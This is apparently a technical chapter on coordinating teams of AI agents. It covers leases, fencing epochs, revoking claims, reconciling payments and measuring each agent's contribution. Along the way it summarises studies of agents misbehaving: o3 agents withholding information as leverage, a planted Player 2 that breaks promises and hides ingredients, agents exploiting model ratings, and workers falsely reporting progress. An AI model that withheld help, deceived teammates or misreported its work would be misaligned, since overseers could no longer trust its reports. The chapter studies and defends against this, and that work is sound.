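Some work that takes a long time to verify fully can be partly checked quickly. Confirming that a security review found every defect would mean repeating the review, but the reading logs that Smyth and colleagues used show immediately whether the agent opened every file. FaithDetector similarly compares a report with the agent's records without repeating the work. These checks can expose a false report of how the work was done, but they can't establish that the work was good.

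Real outcomes are often the hardest evidence to obtain. Park and Choi's simulator returned a number immediately, but a real website might need weeks of visitors to show whether a change helped. Sign-ups also vary by chance, so a rule that accepts only measured increases would sometimes reject real improvements. It would also reject useful maintenance that leaves sign-ups unchanged and changes that reduce them at first but help later. Building the measurement takes work too, and the right measure differs between services. Park and Choi consider this justified for long-running agents, but not for short tasks that someone can check from the output. They have not tested whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

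A slow check can also interfere with leases. If a worker on a 15-minute lease submits a file and the review takes 20 minutes, the worker would lose the task even though it submitted on time. The coordinator can pause the lease during the review, as it can while a worker waits for an approval, but the check then needs its own time limit because a stalled checker could also hold up the task.

### What a failed check should trigger

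The response to a check should depend on what the check established. If a test ran on the right version of the file and failed, the coordinator should send the worker the test's output. In Park and Choi's proposed design, the evaluator writes each rejection to a file that the agent must read before its next cycle. This stops the agent from forgetting the failure or describing it as progress.

A model's negative opinion is weaker evidence. The judge in their experiment rejected 38% of real improvements, so a coordinator that discarded work after one such verdict would lose many of them. It should first look for evidence that can settle the question, such as a test, a source document or a person who can use the result. If none is available, it can keep the output and mark it unsettled, as VeriHarness does with claims it can't resolve.

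The coordinator should also compare a failed unit with what the worker reported about it. If the worker reported that file 4 still fails, the report was accurate and the file just needs more work. If the worker reported that file 4 had passed, the coordinator has to check the worker's other work too, which in the sampling example means the remaining eight files and anything other agents have already built on them. A system that pays its workers can withhold payment until those checks are complete.

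## Revoking a claim and handing the task on

Revoking a claim safely takes more than closing it. When a lease runs out, the coordinator can take the task away by changing one record, but the worker may not know about the change and may keep working. Changing the record also cannot reverse a payment the worker has already sent.

### The steps and their order

1. A lease expires or a stall alarm goes off.
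2. The coordinator makes a last request for evidence, with a short time limit. It looks for a newly passed test, a build that is still producing output or a pending approval, and doesn't accept an explanation alone.
3. If it finds nothing, it closes the claim and raises the task's ownership epoch in a single write. The ownership epoch is a number that goes up each time the task changes hands.
4. It sends the new epoch to every system that accepts the worker's output, so that these systems refuse anything with a lower number.
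5. It copies the worker's output, runs the tests on the copy and saves whatever passes as a checkpoint. It also keeps the rest, marked as unchecked.
6. It lists the effects that the worker has sent to the outside world, such as payments and emails, and finds out which of them took place.
7. It gives the task to another worker, along with the new epoch, the checkpoint and a note on why the last claim ended.
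8. It refuses later writes from the first worker and tells that worker that it no longer holds the task.

If the coordinator saved the files before raising the epoch, the first worker could still be changing them. If it reassigned the task before the other systems had the new epoch, both workers could write at once. And if it closed the claim and raised the epoch in separate writes, a crash between them would leave a task that nobody holds but that still accepts the old worker's output.

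In the 12-file example with a 15-minute lease, the sequence could go like this:

| Minute | What happens | Task's epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | File 3 passes and the first worker blocks | 1 |
| 33 | The lease expires and the coordinator looks for evidence | 1 |
| 34 | The coordinator finds none and closes the claim | 2 |
| 35 | Files 1 to 3 have passed again, and a second worker starts on file 4 | 2 |
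| 40 | The first worker's tool call returns, and it tries to write file 4 under epoch 1 | 2 |
| 89 | The second worker finishes the last file | 2 |

A program can usually carry out the whole sequence. Ending a claim by mistake wastes time, but the files are still there and another worker can finish them. A person has to make the decision if the coordinator can't find out whether an irreversible effect took place, or if several workers in a row have lost the same task.

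*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends always requiring human approval for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage, however well earlier ones went. Its author lets agents restart services without asking but requires a new confirmation for every branch deletion. By the same reasoning, a coordinator can archive the first worker's files automatically but should get human approval before deleting them.

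### Why the first worker can still write

A lease determines who should be working on a task, but it doesn't stop the system from accepting writes from a worker whose lease has expired. Such writes may arrive because the worker woke up late, because a broken network connection recovered after the coordinator reassigned the task, or because a write sent before the lease expired was delayed.

The remedy comes from lock services, which let one program at a time use a shared resource. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts that Burrows described it in 2006 for Chubby, Google's lock service. A program that holds a Chubby lock receives a number for its period of ownership and sends it with every request. The server receiving the request checks this number instead of trusting that the program still holds the lock. Martin Kleppmann's 2016 article on distributed locking popularized the idea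 under the name "fencing token".

At minute 40, the first worker hasn't read the message that it lost the task, because the worker was blocked when the coordinator sent it. The worker tries to write its version of file 4 with epoch 1 attached. The file store has had epoch 2 on record since minute 34, so it rejects the write. The outcome depends on where the system compares the epochs.

| Where the system checks the epoch | The write at minute 40 |
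|---|---|
| In the coordinator, when it assigns the task | Succeeds, because the check took place at minute 0 |
| In the worker, just before it writes | Usually fails, but succeeds if the worker checks, pauses and then writes |
| In the file store, as part of the write | Fails |
| Nowhere | Succeeds |

If the store doesn't check, the old version of file 4 replaces the one the second worker has nearly finished. The second worker's next test may then fail for no visible reason, or pass on code it didn't write. The first worker moves on to file 5, and from then on both workers go through the same list and overwrite each other's work. If the first worker resumed later, it could also replace a file that had already passed, and a coordinator that hadn't stored the file's hash would still count it as verified.

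The store also has to get the new epoch from the coordinator. If it only tracked the highest epoch in the writes it had received, and the second worker hadn't written anything by minute 40, that epoch would still be 1 and the store would accept the first worker's file.

An ordinary folder doesn't compare epochs. The coordinator can put a small program in front of it that checks the epoch of each write, but this works only if workers have no other way to reach the folder. Alternatively, each worker can have its own copy of the files, and the coordinator checks the epoch when it merges a copy into the shared version. The first worker can then keep writing to its own copy without affecting the shared version.

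Killing the old process is a sensible extra step, but a coordinator that has lost contact with the machine can't confirm that the process has stopped. Even if it has, a request it sent earlier may still arrive.

The epoch also has to survive a coordinator crash. If the coordinator kept it only in memory and restarted the count at 1, the system would accept the first worker's writes again. A single database that saves its changes reliably is enough for a modest number of agents, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*.

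A current epoch only gives a worker the right to have its output checked, so the second worker's files still have to pass their tests. If the coordinator lets the same worker retry instead of reassigning the task, the epoch stays the same but the attempt gets a new number, so that a late report from the earlier attempt can't change the task's state.

A team can test this by pausing a worker, letting the coordinator reassign its task and then resuming the worker. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also suggests restarting the coordinator in the middle of a task and giving it outdated information. It cites Sieve, a testing tool that found bugs this way in mature controllers for Kubernetes, a system that manages software across groups of machines. The controllers' logic had worked correctly as long as they had accurate information.

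### Payments and emails that have already gone out

Suppose the call that blocked the first worker at minute 18 was a $50 payment for a licence it needed for file 4. After the coordinator raises the epoch at minute 34, the payment service refuses new requests under epoch 1. But the service may have accepted the original request at minute 18 and lost only the reply. If the second worker now buys the licence, the team may pay twice.

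Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, analyse this problem for agents that share a budget. They use an epoch to exclude earlier holders, but never as evidence that an earlier effect did not happen. In their example, a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and gives workers A and B the right to make one each. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator declares A dead, takes back its unused right and gives it to B, which makes another payment. Then A's payment goes through. Each step looked reasonable, but the team made three payments when it was allowed two.

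A longer timeout wouldn't solve this. However long the coordinator waits, a payment that never happened looks the same as one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money reserved until one of three things happens:

- The payment service confirms the payment with a receipt.
- The service proves that it never accepted the request and, because it now has a higher epoch on record, never will.
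- The coordinator writes the money off permanently.

The proof requires the higher epoch because without it, a delayed request could arrive after the service had correctly reported having no record of that request. The higher epoch alone isn't sufficient, because it doesn't cancel a request the service has already accepted.

Writing the money off can leave part of the budget unused even though no payment took place. The guarantee also depends on every payment going through a gateway that checks these rules and can reliably report what happened, which many services don't offer. Zhu and Wang support the design with proofs, a computer search of a limited model and crash tests with two processes. They did not test it in production or with live language models.

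Making the operation safe to repeat is often easier. The worker attaches a key to the payment, such as "12-file job, licence for file 4", and the second worker sends the same request with the same key. If the service has already taken the money, it returns the original result instead of charging again. The key has to identify the purchase. If it identified the attempt, the second worker's request would look like a new purchase. If it identified only the customer, the service might refuse a second licence that the team needed. The service also has to reserve the key before it takes the money. Otherwise, if two requests arrive at the same time, it could see the key as unused for both and charge twice.

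The key prevents the current worker from paying again for something that an earlier worker already bought. The epoch is also needed because a worker that has lost the task could otherwise keep buying things under new keys.

| Operation by the first worker | What the coordinator can do if the outcome is unknown |
|---|---|
| Running a test or searching the files | Let the second worker do it again |
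| Payment to a service that recognises repeated keys | Send the request again with the same key |
| Email without such a key | Look in the sent folder, and ask a person if that doesn't settle it |
| Deletion of customer records | Check the database, and have a person decide how to continue |

Reconciliation means checking the outside world to find out what happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* demonstrates why a system needs a state for "unknown". In the demonstration, a program was killed after it had asked a server to merge a code change but before it had recorded the result. A simple version of the program asked for the merge again after restarting and reported success without alerting anyone. Another version, which had recorded its intention before sending the request, found the unfinished entry, alerted a person and marked the run as failed. The second version looks worse on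 a dashboard, but its record was accurate. This was one demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such crashes happen.

An unknown outcome should hold up as little work as possible. If nobody can confirm the payment for file 4, the second worker can still convert files 5 to 12. In another of the author's systems, one record covered both a harmless read and an irreversible change. When the read failed, the system marked both as finished and stopped reporting the change, even though it had never made the change. The watchdog meant to catch this relied on the same record, so it raised no alarm.

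### What three systems hand on

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home system in which a root agent gives tasks to manager agents on other devices. A separate agent records every assignment and result in a version-controlled store. If a manager misses two heartbeats in a row, the root agent uses this record to sort the manager's subtasks into confirmed, in flight and blocked.

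When a manager fails, the system closes the confirmed subtasks. It reassigns a subtask that is in flight only if another working manager has the necessary capability and the current rules permit the action. Otherwise, the system either hands the subtask to a person or queues it, waiting longer after each failed try. Suppose a manager fails while preparing a living room for a film. The lights are confirmed as dimmed and need no further work. Only the manager on the phone can control the television, so that subtask has to wait for that phone or for a person.

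Commands "in flight" include those that the device carried out but nobody recorded. Repeating such a command does little harm if it is "set the light to 20%", because the second command changes nothing, but repeating "toggle the light" would undo the first. HearthNet's agents load the device's last recorded state before proposing an action, which helps if that record is up to date.

Each command also carries a short-lived permission tied to a particular version of the shared record. In tests, the system rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid permissions, and it made no false rejections. These tests show that the check works with four agents and about ten devices in one home, but not how reliable it is at a larger scale.

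When an agent dies in Marcus, the commits on its branch survive and pass to the next agent. Marcus returns the task to the board and attaches a note with the old agent's name, its reported progress, the time it spent and the reason for the revocation. The note also includes instructions to merge the old branch and review its commits before continuing.

This saves work, but it isn't yet a checkpoint, because the hand-over doesn't require those commits to pass a test. If the first worker in the 12-file example had committed a broken half of file 4, the second would merge that too. Changes that the old agent hadn't committed aren't on the branch. The note expires after 24 hours, so an agent that takes the task later doesn't get it with its instructions, although a copy remains as a comment on the board.

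According to its design document, Marcus creates a new lease for an agent that reports progress after losing its task. The document says the task should appear free only briefly, but in its example another agent takes a freed task within five seconds. Two agents could then hold the same task, and the document doesn't mention an epoch that would exclude one of them. The current code may behave differently, since a late report there doesn't renew an expired lease. Separate branches keep the agents from overwriting each other's files, so the likely result is duplicated work and a difficult merge.

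*A Scalable Pipeline for LLM-Teacher Distillation Labeling* (Yenugula, 2026) uses a much simpler rule for workers that label short texts. A worker claims a batch of 50 texts by changing its status from "pending" to "running". If the batch is still running after 60 seconds, the system sets it back to "pending" so another worker can claim it. Workers cannot extend a claim with a heartbeat, and they leave no hand-over note.

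The rule suits this work because the batches are small. At the published speeds, a batch takes about two seconds or less, so few healthy workers should reach the limit, and losing a batch wastes little work. Yenugula points out that a shorter limit recovers lost batches sooner but also takes batches from more healthy workers.

When a late result arrives, another worker has normally taken over the batch, so the system discards the result. But if the system checked only that the status was "running", it could accept the late result, because the status would be "running" again once another worker had claimed the batch. Yenugula accepts that a late result may sometimes overwrite the new one, since the labels would be identical. For code, where two workers rarely write the same thing, the system would need an epoch.

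In a test with 2,000 simulated tasks, two of the four workers were killed after 0.3 seconds. The pipeline completed every task, while a system with fixed queues and no time limit lost 953. Most of that difference probably came from letting workers take tasks from each other's queues, rather than from the 60-second rule. A dead worker leaves at most one claimed batch behind, so the rule can have recovered only about two tasks. The rest were waiting in the dead workers' queues, where the surviving workers could take them.

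| | HearthNet | Marcus | Labelling pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ends the claim | Two missed heartbeats | An expired lease and unusually long silence | 60 seconds |
| What the next worker gets | Subtasks not yet confirmed, and the shared record | Committed code and a note | The whole batch again |
| What happens to late work | The system rejects it, and the agent has to ask for new permission | The agent may get a new lease | The system discards it or overwrites identical labels |

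### When the worker was healthy after all

Suppose file 4 was just difficult, and the first worker would have finished it at minute 40. With eight more files at six minutes each, the job would have ended at minute 88. Instead, the coordinator revokes the claim at minute 34, and the second worker starts file 4 from scratch at minute 35. If the second worker also needs 22 minutes, it finishes the file at minute 57 and the job at minute 105, which is 17 minutes later than if the coordinator had waited.

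The coordinator can avoid most of this by refusing the late write but keeping the work. When the first worker submits file 4 at minute 40, the coordinator saves it separately and runs the test. If the file passes, the coordinator adds it to the shared version under the current epoch and tells the second worker to go on to file 5. The job then ends at minute 88 after all, and the mistake causes only five minutes of duplicated work.

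The first worker's knowledge of the old format is harder to recover. A blocked worker can't answer questions, so workers should add what they've learned to the checkpoint whenever a file passes.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that the coordinator account for the overhead of reassignment when planning, and leave running tasks where they are unless it has a specific reason to move them. A worker that is only slightly slower than the others should therefore keep its task.

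A worse outcome is a task that passes from worker to worker without ever being finished. Suppose file 9 takes any worker 40 minutes, but the lease lasts only 15. Each worker will lose the file before finishing it. If each one starts the file from the beginning, none of them will ever finish it, even though every worker is healthy and the coordinator follows its rules.

The coordinator can double the lease for that file after each failure. The first two holders of file 9 lose it after 15 and 30 minutes, and the third finishes it within its 60-minute lease, so 45 minutes are lost. In general, let $L$ be the first lease, $D$ the time that the file really takes, and $k$ the number of failures before a lease is long enough. The last lease that was too short lasted $2^{k-1}L$, which is less than $D$. The time lost is therefore

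$$L + 2L + \dots + 2^{k-1}L = (2^k - 1)\,L < 2D - L$$

The coordinator never loses more than twice the time the file takes, even if it had no estimate of that time at the start. However, a worker that stalls during the third attempt can hold the file for an hour.

Waiting longer between attempts, as HearthNet does, helps when the tool that file 9 needs is temporarily unavailable. In that case, letting the next worker start later is more useful than giving it more time.

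The coordinator must also limit the number of attempts at each file. If 5% of attempts at ordinary files take longer than the lease, the chance that three independent attempts at one file all run out of time is $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000. After three failures, the coordinator should therefore suspect the file, the instructions or the lease rather than the workers. A person can split the file into smaller units, correct the instructions or supply what is missing.

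The limit should count failed attempts at the same work unit, not every handover. A task is slow but will finish if each of its four workers got two more files to pass, whereas a task whose last three workers all lost their claim at file 9 needs help.

### The price of refusing to continue

A coordinator can avoid many of these mistakes by refusing to continue whenever its records don't agree. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks this can have in *LoopSkill*, a control system for coding agents that changes a task's state only if the task, worker, code version and report all match. If the system can't tell whether a message arrived, it looks for evidence of the original instead of sending another.

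The experiment used 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and allowed 30 minutes for each. An independent program then tested the code, whether or not the agents had completed their procedure.

| System | Correct solutions |
|---|---|
| One coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| A coding agent and a reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill, with a coding agent and a reviewer | 7 of 19 |

None of LoopSkill's 19 scored runs reached its final "finished" state, including the seven with correct code. A coordinator that relied on that state would have treated all 19 tasks as unfinished and might have given the seven solved ones to new workers.

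Only three of the 19 failures occurred because LoopSkill couldn't establish what had happened to a message. In those runs, it did not resend the message and kept checking until it had used up its permitted repairs. Eight runs failed because a report didn't match the required format or identify the code correctly, six because of problems starting up or identifying tasks, and two because an agent broke the rules at the start. Most of the failures therefore came from requiring a language model to copy identifiers and fill in strict forms, not from caution about unknown effects.

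The comparison is also uncertain. Zhao and colleagues had planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing interim results, and they call it exploratory. On the 18 tasks where they could compare the two systems directly, the agent and reviewer solved every task LoopSkill solved and four more, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also doesn't measure how many wrong changes of state LoopSkill prevented, so it gives some idea of LoopSkill's drawbacks but not of this benefit.

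Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping the checks but having ordinary software fill in the identifiers. When it is unclear whether a message arrived, the software would search for a limited time and return one of four answers: it found the original, there is none and sending again is safe, there are duplicates, or the outcome is still unknown. Duplicates block the task and an unknown outcome pauses it, so both cases need a deadline and a person to receive the alert. Otherwise, the coordinator stalls the task again after taking it from a stalled worker.

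## Finding members of a team who contribute nothing

An agent can also contribute nothing while its teammates finish every task. Suppose three workers are converting 12 files. By minute 42, worker A has converted seven and worker B five, and all 12 pass their tests. Worker C has sent 40 messages and claimed four files, but released them without converting any. Verified progress is 12 out of 12, and it would be the same without C.

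C would rank first by messages sent and close to the others by tasks claimed. Counting the verified files each worker delivered does identify C, but this count can be unfair too, because C's messages may have included the explanation of the old format that A and B needed. A lead agent's account of who did what is also weak evidence, since the delegated reviews in OverclaimBench rarely disclosed which files nobody had opened.

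Message counts can mislead, because a team that sends more messages may complete fewer tasks. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave teams of ten agents tasks that required exchanging information. Over a whole run, teams running on OpenAI's o3 sent roughly 1,000 messages and completed 34 tasks (29.0 messages per task), while teams on Gemini 2.5 Pro sent roughly 500 and completed 161 (3.1 per task). But fewer messages aren't always better, because a program that played perfectly sent 7.7 per task.

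### A reasoning agent that returned blanks

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an idle member in a team of two agents trained with ReMA to solve maths problems. A meta-thinking agent plans the solution and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. The agents take turns, and both run on the same model with different instructions. ReMA rewards only the final answer and credits every turn equally, so a blank turn in a successful run receives as much credit as a useful one.

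One problem was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent did the whole calculation itself, missed that E appears twice, and got 2,520. The reasoning agent returned a blank and then repeated 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 1,260, which the reasoning agent could have found by counting the letters.

Zhang and colleagues measure how much a step matters by blocking the model's attention to it and checking how much the model's predictions for the next step change. They express the change as a KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. A low value suggests that the step hardly affected what came next, as when it is blank or copies the other agent's work.

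Before ReMA training, the meta-thinking agent and the reasoning agent both had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the meta-thinking agent's grew. The pair's accuracy on MATH500, a set of maths problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions not to give trivial answers raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

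The paper traces the imbalance to a detail of the training objective. To stop long runs from dominating, ReMA divides each run's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both reach the right answer, each turn in the short run has a weight of 1/2 and each turn in the long run 1/4. Let $T_S$ and $T_L$ be the numbers of turns in the short and long runs, and $\kappa$ the size of the long run's update at a given turn relative to the short run's, before the division. The short run gets the larger update whenever

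$$\kappa < \frac{T_L}{T_S}$$

Runs with blank or copied turns were shorter than other runs in the first 20 training steps, so training would have reinforced them. The paper adds that short runs also get a smaller penalty when they fail, but by the same formula, each turn in a short run gets a larger penalty. The explanation therefore fits best for problems that the pair solves with or without blank or copied turns.

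The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division and adds a reward for influence. It estimates a step's influence by comparing the probability of the next step with and without the earlier step in the history. It then averages this estimate over steps from other runs that express nearly the same idea, so that the score doesn't depend on one particular wording. As printed, the formula gives a negative score to a step that made the next one more likely, so anyone reusing it should check the sign. The reasoning agent also learns to discard its earlier answers and start again when they have misled it.

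The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Parameters | One agent, trained alone | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

A single agent beat the ReMA pair at every model size, so a coordinator could have found the problem by comparing the two. With the remedy, the pair beat the single agent. The reward for influence seems to matter, because leaving it out lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the OlympiadBench problems from 52.3 to 45.3. Some of the other gains come from very few problems. For example, the same model's rise from 13.3% to 20.0% on AIME24 was two more correct answers out of 30.

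These are small models working on maths. An agent can also have a lot of influence without helping, as the meta-thinking agent did when it miscounted in the ELLIPSE problem. The measure requires access to the model's internal calculations or token probabilities, which people who rent their models may not have. Zhang and colleagues also tried having another model rate each turn, but training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to the agents learning to exploit the ratings.

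### Agents that withhold help and agents that can't do the task

An agent may contribute little because it won't help or because it can't do the work, and Yadav and colleagues tried to separate the two. Each of their ten agents held different pieces of information and always had two open tasks, each requiring four pieces. Over 20 rounds, an agent could ask others for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks. Sending was free, and the sender kept its own copy. The instructions told all agents to maximise the team's total revenue, although each agent's revenue came only from the tasks it submitted.

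The experimenters then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, agents still had to decide whether to send what others needed. When the system answered all the requests, agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the 204 completed under perfect play.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
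|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly with nothing automated, but for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information when asked and was poor at asking for it. o3 could ask and submit almost perfectly, but its teams failed when they depended on its agents to send things. In 39.3% of the private notes that o3 wrote before acting, it mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. One note described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

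The method doesn't always separate the two causes clearly. o3-mini completed far fewer tasks when the system automated its requests, which Yadav and colleagues interpret as withholding. But it had answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary runs, and only 0.1% of its notes contained such language. With automated requests, it also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95.4% in the ordinary runs, so the automated requests may have overwhelmed it.

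The remedy depends on the cause. The experimenters offered agents a bonus, worth 10% of a task's value, for each piece of information they shared. This raised o3's output from 34.4 to 100.0 tasks per run, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 11.8 to 14.2. Instructing agents to ask for what they need, send what others request, and submit immediately raised o3's output to 62.8 tasks per run and doubled GPT-5-mini's. All eight models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

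A coordinator can test a worker that delivers nothing by sending it a request it is able to answer and, separately, a small task with all the inputs attached. If the worker completes the task but ignores the request, giving it more information or a simpler task won't help.

### Whether teammates notice a misaligned member

Teammates may notice a bad colleague before the coordinator does. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) tested this in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Four agents, all running GPT-5.4 mini, had three minutes to serve as many soups as possible and could talk in a shared chat. In three quarters of the 720 episodes, Player 2 had hidden instructions that made it misbehave about 30% of the time, in one of three ways.

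| What Player 2 did | Teammates directed a correction at it | One message also described the problem | Recovery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised one thing and did another | 90% of episodes | 61% | Clear |
| Took over other players' jobs | 88% | 54% | Smaller and less stable |
| Left ingredients on out-of-the-way tables | 97% | 31% | Little |

Teammates nearly always pointed to Player 2, but this didn't reliably help the team recover. In 64 of the 90 episodes with misplaced ingredients, they repeated a request without adding information. They could see that ingredients were missing, but not that Player 2 had put them in the wrong place several steps earlier. Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover when one message both names the agent and describes the problem. The three kinds of misbehaviour also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the wording caused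 the recovery.

No teammate could remove Player 2 or change how it acted, so "correction" here means reorganising the others' work around it. When Player 2 broke its promises, 48.3% of the correcting messages announced that the speaker would do something different. Reorganising helps the team, but a coordinator that looks only at the number of soups may miss the problem.

The experimenters also told agents more firmly to identify whoever was causing a breakdown. Average output rose from 2.7 to 4.8 soups in teams with the agent that misplaced ingredients, but fell from 8.0 to 5.0 in teams where everyone cooperated. Agents blamed each other for ordinary delays and interrupted their work to respond. On these figures, the stronger instruction raises average output only if more than 59% of teams contain such an agent. Each average comes from 30 episodes, and the averages over all three kitchen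 layouts are less extreme, so the trade-off may differ elsewhere. A coordinator that watches the flow of ingredients could look for the fault without requiring every agent to monitor the others.

### The bystander effect with simulated peers

People often make less effort, or loaf, in larger groups. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, report something similar in language models, but they didn't test a working team. They gave a model a problem and a wrong answer presented as the consensus of up to five other models. When the answer was attributed to two peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% in tests based on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and from 100% to 23% in tests based on SWE-bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell to 59%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loafing with any number of peers.

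The peers were simulated and exchanged no live messages with the model, so the experiment measures how a model reacts when it expects others to have dealt with the problem, not how much work agents do in a running team. It also can't fully separate idleness from conformity. In one condition with two peers, the models' internal reasoning scored 0.68 for validity, but only 23% of the final answers were correct. Many of these models had apparently done the work and then reported the wrong answer. A coordinator that needs independent opinions can avoid some of this conformity by collecting every answer before showing any to the other agents.

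### Contribution by removal and the Shapley value

All these studies show that activity is a poor measure of contribution. A more direct measure compares what the team achieves with and without an agent. Let $N$ be the set of agents and $V(S)$ the value of the result that a group $S$ would produce. Agent $i$'s contribution by removal is

$$V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Suppose that agents A and B would each complete a task worth 1 on their own, and that agent C does nothing. Removing either A or B doesn't change the result, because the other still finishes the task. All three agents therefore get 0, so the measure can't distinguish the two capable agents from the idle one.

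The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time, records how much each one adds on arrival, and averages this over all possible orders. With $n$ agents, agent $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

If A joins before B, A adds 1 and B adds 0, and the reverse is true if B joins first. C adds nothing in any order. A and B therefore get 1/2 each and C gets 0.

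| Situation | Removal: A, B, C | Shapley value: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| The task needs both A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

The Shapley values add up to $V(N) - V(\emptyset)$, which makes them convenient for dividing a payment. Removal is more useful for deciding whether to drop one agent. If either A or B is enough, each has a removal value of 0, but the team can drop only one of them.

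Both measures depend on how the coordinator defines $V$. Suppose A and B each need six minutes per file. If $V$ is the number of files converted by minute 72, either agent alone can convert all 12, so each has a removal value of 0. If $V$ is the number converted by minute 36, they convert 12 together but either alone converts only six, so each has a removal value of 6. If speed matters, $V$ has to include it, along with the cost of running each agent.

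An agent can also make a negative contribution, for example by hiding ingredients. The kitchen experiment doesn't measure this directly, because it compares the team that has a misaligned Player 2 with a team that has a cooperative one, instead of with a three-player team. The difference between the two teams' results is the value of replacing the agent. A coordinator that can easily start another worker may find this more useful than the value of removing the agent.

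### What it takes to estimate a contribution

A single finished run shows $V(N)$ but not what would have happened without one of the agents. The coordinator has to run the task again with that agent missing, and repeat this because language models don't give the same result every time. If $V$ is the success rate and is close to 50%, comparing two teams with $r$ runs each gives a difference with a standard error of about

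$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{r}}$$

With 200 runs per team and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two teams' success rates is five percentage points, which is barely precise enough to detect a ten-point contribution. For a team of $n$ agents, measuring contributions by removal requires results for $n+1$ teams, which are the full team and each team with one agent missing. Calculating exact Shapley values requires results for every possible group of agents, or $2^n-1$ teams.

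| Agents | Runs for removal | Runs for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 204,600 |
| 20 | 4,200 | About 210 million |

A coordinator can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of joining orders, but each order still requires results for up to $n$ groups. Both methods are suitable for checking whether a team that does similar jobs every day needs all its agents, but neither makes sense for checking one worker on a single task. The influence scores that Zhang and colleagues use avoid the extra runs, but despite being "Shapley-inspired", they don't compare different groups of agents.

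To save compute, the coordinator can first replace one suspected agent with a program that returns blanks and rerun a few dozen old tasks. If the results barely change, the agent is probably idle or redundant. To find out which, the coordinator can restore the agent and remove the teammate that does similar work. If the team then fails, the suspected agent can't do that work. If the team still succeeds, the agent may be a useful reserve, provided no third agent took over.

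### Reviewers and monitors

Some agents contribute to a team without delivering any files. Suppose a worker converts 12 files, three of them incorrectly, and a reviewer finds those three and sends them back for correction. The team delivers 12 correct files with the reviewer and nine without it. Measured by removing it from the team, the reviewer contributes three files, even though it converts none itself.

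This works only if $V$ counts correct files. If the coordinator's tests miss the three errors, $V$ is 12 with or without the reviewer, and the review looks like wasted time. Measuring a reviewer's contribution requires a better check than the reviewer, at least on a sample of jobs.

A reviewer's contribution also varies from job to job. If one job in four contains three false files and the others contain none, the reviewer adds nothing in three quarters of jobs but an average of 0.75 files per job. A coordinator that judged the reviewer by the latest job alone would usually conclude that it was idle. The same is true of a monitor that watches for stalls, since on most days it has nothing to report.

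The coordinator can test a reviewer or monitor by planting known faults. It could give the reviewer a batch with three false files, or pause a worker and time how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. It should also include cases without faults, because an agent that rejects everything would catch every planted fault.

### When payment makes work worthwhile

Identifying an idle agent is one way to deal with it. If the agent or its owner responds to payment, the coordinator can also make idleness unprofitable. Let $w$ be the payment for a task, $c$ the cost of doing it, $d$ a deposit that the worker loses if caught, and $p$ the probability of catching a worker that submits a false result. An honest worker gains $w-c$. An idle one keeps the payment with probability $1-p$ and loses the deposit with probability $p$. Work pays at least as well as idleness when

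$$w-c \ge (1-p)\,w - p\,d, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p\,(w+d) \ge c$$

With a payment of 10 and a cost of 4, the coordinator has to catch at least 40% of false results if there is no deposit, or 20% if there is a deposit of 10.

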